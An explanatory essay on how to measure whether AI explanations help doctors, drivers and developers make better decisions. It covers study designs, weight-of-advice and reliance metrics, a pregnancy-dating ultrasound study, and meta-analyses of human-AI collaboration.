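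The same caution can cause harm if people act on it at the wrong moment. A wrong message might lead a driver in a Level 3 car to grab the wheel during a correct manoeuvre. Kaufman and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. A robotaxi passenger might stop the ride in a worse place than where the car was heading.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a car could show separate indicators for its explanations and its driving, so that passengers know when only the explanation has failed. They add that this could mislead people if the two systems are connected. A company should therefore reassure passengers this way only after checking, on recorded drives, that wrong explanations are no more common before bad manoeuvres than before good ones. If they are more common, passengers are right to be uneasy about a wrong explanation, and engineers should look for the fault before anyone rewrites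 the explanation.

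## Measuring whether an explanation helps

A car maker that rewrites its messages to passengers, or a hospital that adds reasons to an alert, needs to check whether the change helps people make better decisions. Researchers seldom do this. Kraft and colleagues cite surveys of explainable AI research that found only about 20% of evaluations involved users, and about 5% gave real users a real task in its usual setting.

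### A protocol with three conditions

Suppose a hospital wants to test explanations for an AI that reads chest X-rays. It could recruit 30 of its doctors, choose 150 past cases whose diagnosis is now certain, and divide the cases into three equally difficult sets of 50, with the AI wrong on 10 cases in each set. Every doctor reads one set without AI, one with the AI's answer alone, and one with the answer and its explanation. The hospital randomly assigns which set each doctor reads in each condition, and which condition comes first.

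| Part of the protocol | What the hospital could miss without it |
|---|---|
| A condition without AI | The AI makes doctors worse, or adds nothing |
| A condition with the AI's answer alone | The answer produced the whole improvement, and the explanation none of it |
| Enough cases in which the AI is wrong | The explanation persuades doctors of wrong answers |
| The people who will use the system | Its own staff react differently from students or online volunteers |
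| The usual time limit and interruptions | Nobody on the ward has time to read the explanation |
| Random order | Doctors improved through practice, or got worse through tiredness |
| A main outcome fixed in advance | The one good result among many was luck |

Studies that test many outcomes can find an effect by chance. If an explanation did nothing and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Time pressure can also change the result. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports over-reliance in some studies, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time pressure influenced the decision.

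The hospital has to decide how many wrong AI answers to include in the test. If the AI errs in 5% of real cases, a set of 50 would contain only two or three errors, too few to learn much from. With 10 errors per set, the hospital can measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but the overall accuracy will reflect an error rate of 20% instead of 5%. Suppose doctors with the AI's answer alone are right in 90% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and that explanations change these figures to 92% and 48%. In the test, explanations would lower overall accuracy from 84.0% to 83.2%. At the real error rate, they would raise it from 88.5% to 89.8%. The hospital should weight the two figures by the real error rate, and look separately at how serious the extra mistakes are. Doctors who notice that one answer in five is wrong may also become more careful than they would be on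 the ward, which is a reason not to add more errors than necessary.

Some decisions have no certain right answer. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* describes an experiment on antidepressants in which five experts scored the possible drugs for each invented patient. The researchers used the highest-scoring drug as correct advice and the lowest-scoring as incorrect advice, and combined each with different forms of explanation. Researchers can test dangerous advice in a mock ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice.

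Even when the order is random, one condition can still affect the next. A doctor who has learned from explanations that the AI misreads pacemakers will remember this when the explanations are gone, so the two AI conditions will look more alike than they are. With enough participants, it is better to give one group the AI's answer alone and another group the answer with explanations. A hospital with only a dozen specialists can't do that, and has to accept the problem or leave several weeks between conditions.

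A fourth condition, with explanations taken from other cases, is worth adding if there are enough participants. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite a non-medical experiment in which explanations moved people further towards the AI's answer, but poor explanations moved them just as far as good ones. If doctors respond equally to the right explanation and one from another case, they are not using the explanation's content.

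A car maker can follow the same plan in a simulator. Participants drive the car themselves, supervise the automated car without messages, and supervise it with messages. In some scenes the automated car misses a hazard. The main outcome could be the share of scenes in which participants respond correctly, by taking over when the car misses a hazard and leaving it alone otherwise.

### What to measure

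Studies need to report people's accuracy separately for cases in which the AI was right and cases in which it was wrong. An explanation that raises accuracy when the AI is right but lowers it when the AI is wrong has made people more likely to follow the AI. An explanation that raises accuracy in both kinds of case has helped them judge when to follow it.

When people give a number, such as a dose or an age, researchers can also measure how far the AI moved them. The weight of advice is

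$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a clinician looks at an ultrasound image and estimates that a pregnancy is 180 days old. The AI's estimate is 200 days, and the clinician settles on 193. The weight of advice is (193 − 180) / (200 − 180) = 13/20 = 0.65, so the clinician moved 65% of the way to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. A value below 0 means they moved away from the estimate, and a value above 1 means they went past it.

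The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the AI's. A clinician who starts at 199 days and ends at 203 would score 4. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) therefore left out images where the clinician's first estimate was less than a week from the AI's.

A weight of 0.65 does not show whether moving towards the AI's estimate was wise. To judge that, Nicolson and colleagues compare the AI's error with the error of the person's first estimate. They count reliance as appropriate if the person moved towards a more accurate AI, or did not move towards a less accurate one. If the pregnancy was really 205 days old, the clinician's first estimate was off by 25 days and the AI's by 5, so moving was appropriate. If it was 183 days old, the clinician's first estimate was off by 3 days and the AI's by 17,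 so moving was over-reliance.

This definition can count a good decision as over-reliance. If the true age was 188 days, the clinician's first estimate was off by 8 days and the AI's by 12, so the move to 193 counts as over-reliance even though it reduces the clinician's error to 5 days. Combining two estimates that miss in opposite directions often reduces the error. Researchers should therefore report the final error alongside appropriate reliance.

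To measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, researchers can ask them how sure they are of each answer, as a percentage. People who say they are 90% sure but are right only 70% of the time are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers should calculate this gap separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, since an explanation may make people more confident in both. Software should record how long each decision takes.

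Developers need different measures because their job is to find and repair faults. A company could give two teams the same models or recorded drives with ten planted faults, and give explanations to only one team.

| Question | Clinician or driver | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Did they get it right? | Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong | Share of the planted faults they found |
| Did the explanation mislead them? | Wrong advice followed | False leads, meaning suspected faults that a test did not confirm |
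| Did they know how sure to be? | Stated confidence compared with accuracy | Stated confidence in a cause compared with the test result |
| How long did it take? | Time per decision | Hours until the repaired model passes a test on new data |

Suppose the team without explanations finds six faults, follows four false leads and spends 30 hours on repairs, while the team with explanations finds seven faults, follows 12 false leads and spends 45 hours. The second team found one more fault, but only 37% of its leads were real, compared with 60% for the first team, and its repairs took an average of 6.4 hours per fault instead of 5. Whether the extra fault justifies the extra work depends on how dangerous that fault was. The company should also include a model with no planted fault, to see how readily each team reports one anyway.

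### Ten clinicians and the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images, spread over weeks 13 to 42 of pregnancy, at each of three stages at least 24 hours apart. They worked first on their own, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. The AI predicted a range of about two weeks, and its explanations marked parts of the image that resembled parts of training images of known age.

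| Average result | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Time per image | not comparable | 17.2 s | 19.6 s |

The predictions clearly helped. Adding the explanations made a statistically significant difference only to confidence. Error fell further, from 15.7 to 14.3 days, but this could easily be due to chance (P = 0.6).

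The explanations may still have had an effect. The P value comes from a test for two separate groups, although the same ten people took part in both stages. Nicolson and colleagues also published each person's change in error, which allows a more suitable calculation. Error fell by an average of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 4.5 days to an increase of 1.7. The results are therefore compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a modest harm. If people vary as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 1.4 days.

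The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians, which the average does not show. With explanations, error fell by 0.2 to 7.1 days for six clinicians and rose by 0.4 to 4.6 days for the other four. One of those four lost interest in the AI's predictions after seeing the explanations and stopped looking at them. This clinician's agreement with the AI fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

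Some of these differences may be ordinary variation. A clinician who judged the same images twice with predictions alone would not give identical answers, and the study did not measure how much those answers would vary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports similarly mixed results from a larger experiment. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, but 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

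The fixed order of the stages makes the small gain harder to interpret. Everyone saw the explanations last, after two rounds of practice, so practice could account for the whole 1.4-day gain. Boredom could also have hidden a larger benefit. Random order would have spread both effects across the conditions.

The AI alone was off by only 9.4 days on average. Someone who copied its estimates would have had a lower error than the group's average at every stage, so in this experiment almost anything that made people follow the AI more would have reduced their error. In the third stage, clinicians ignored better advice more than twice as often as they followed worse advice. A persuasive explanation with no useful content might have reduced error as much as a good one, or more.

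The AI had this large advantage partly because the task was unfamiliar to the sonographers. They normally work out gestational age by measuring the fetal head, but here they had to judge it by eye. To test whether explanations help in practice, a hospital would let sonographers measure first and would include enough images on which the AI does worse than they do.

### Why ratings are a weak substitute

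Asking people whether an explanation was useful is much easier than measuring what they did with it. Nagendran and colleagues compared the two measures with 86 intensive care doctors. In each of 16 sepsis cases, the doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. A case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses and a list of the factors behind them.

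Compared with the doses of doctors who had no advice, the AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, so the explanations added no measurable influence. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than doctors who rated them as useless. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a good way to assess explanations.

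Nicolson and colleagues found the opposite. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to be those whose error fell, with a correlation of −0.74 between the rating and the change in error. But the study included only ten people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9, and the researchers also tested many other characteristics.

The two results can both be right, because the studies measured different things. Nagendran and colleagues measured how close doctors came to the AI's dose, in cases with no agreed correct dose. A doctor might find an explanation useful because it showed that the AI's recommendation was bad, and then choose a dose further from it. Nicolson and colleagues could measure whether people became more accurate. Ratings may follow accuracy in some tasks, but a hospital can only find this out by measuring accuracy, and then it no longer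 needs the ratings as a substitute.

Ratings are still useful for finding out why something failed. One sonographer complained that the marked areas in the training images often bore no relation to the image being judged. A designer can act on that complaint, but could not have learned about the problem from an average error of 14.3 days.

### What the combined experiments show

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so a chance result in any one of them has less influence. They usually express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between participants. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.1 means the averages differ by about one point.

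Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. However, the experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without in the task, the AI or the participants.

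Haag (2026) gives a more direct answer in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, using only experiments that randomly gave some people an AI with explanations and others the AI without explanations or no AI. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several conditions, because what they learn in one can carry over to the next. An AI with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no AI, and by 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same kind of AI without explanations. The gain of 0.09 is about one percentage point in the example above.

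Even that may be too high, because the gain was 0.05 and not significant in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals. The analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and it can't rule out that explanations help a lot in some settings and do harm in others.

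Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that explanations may do little because participants rarely find out whether they were right. They re-examined the experiments in the 2024 analysis, which typically had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (g = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, g was 0.3, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect may be zero.

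The idea is plausible, since someone who learns the outcome can notice which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But none of these experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, and only 24 results come from combining explanations with feedback. When a hospital tests explanations, it should give participants the same feedback its staff normally get. If doctors on the ward never learn what happened to their patients, an experiment that tells them after every case will make the explanations look more useful than they will be in practice.

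The newest analysis is more favourable to explanations, but it answers a different question. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and the gain was larger where the AI gave an explanation (P = 0.002). Explanations from language models may work better than older heatmaps. They may also persuade people to follow a capable AI more often, which would increase the gain without improving people's judgment. The researchers call the finding about explanations exploratory, and it comes from comparing different experiments, so it does not overturn Haag's estimate.

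### After release

A good test result may not last, because patients, roads, software and the way people use the system all change. The clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study used the explanations for one session. Someone who sees them every day may learn to read them well or stop reading them.

A hospital should keep recording how often the AI is right, broken down by patient group and scanner, and how often staff follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. It should also log how often people open the explanation and for how long. After every software update, developers need to check again that the explanation matches the model. Having staff occasionally work through a set of cases without AI would show whether they are losing the ability to work without it. A car maker can record similar data, such as takeovers that proved unnecessary and hazards that drivers left to the car.

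The outcomes in such records are incomplete. If a doctor dismisses an alert and orders no tests, nobody may learn whether the patient had the disease, so dismissals will look more justified than they were. The hospital can correct for this by having a specialist review a random sample of dismissed alerts.

A hospital cannot tell from usage records what effect explanations had, because staff who open them may be more careful anyway, or may open them mostly for difficult patients. To find out, it would have to provide explanations in a random selection of wards while keeping the AI's predictions in all of them. The studies covered here include no field trial of this kind, in hospitals or on public roads. However, Jackson and colleagues point to systems in real use that did not change patients' outcomes because clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first judgment.

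Such a trial would have to be large if the benefit is as small as Haag estimates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 82%, a hospital would need about 6,000 decisions in each arm of the trial, and more if decisions within a ward resemble each other. A busy hospital group could collect that many alerts. A robotaxi company could run a trial more easily by varying the messages at random from ride to ride and counting how often passengers stop the car unnecessarily, though crashes are too rare to serve as the outcome.
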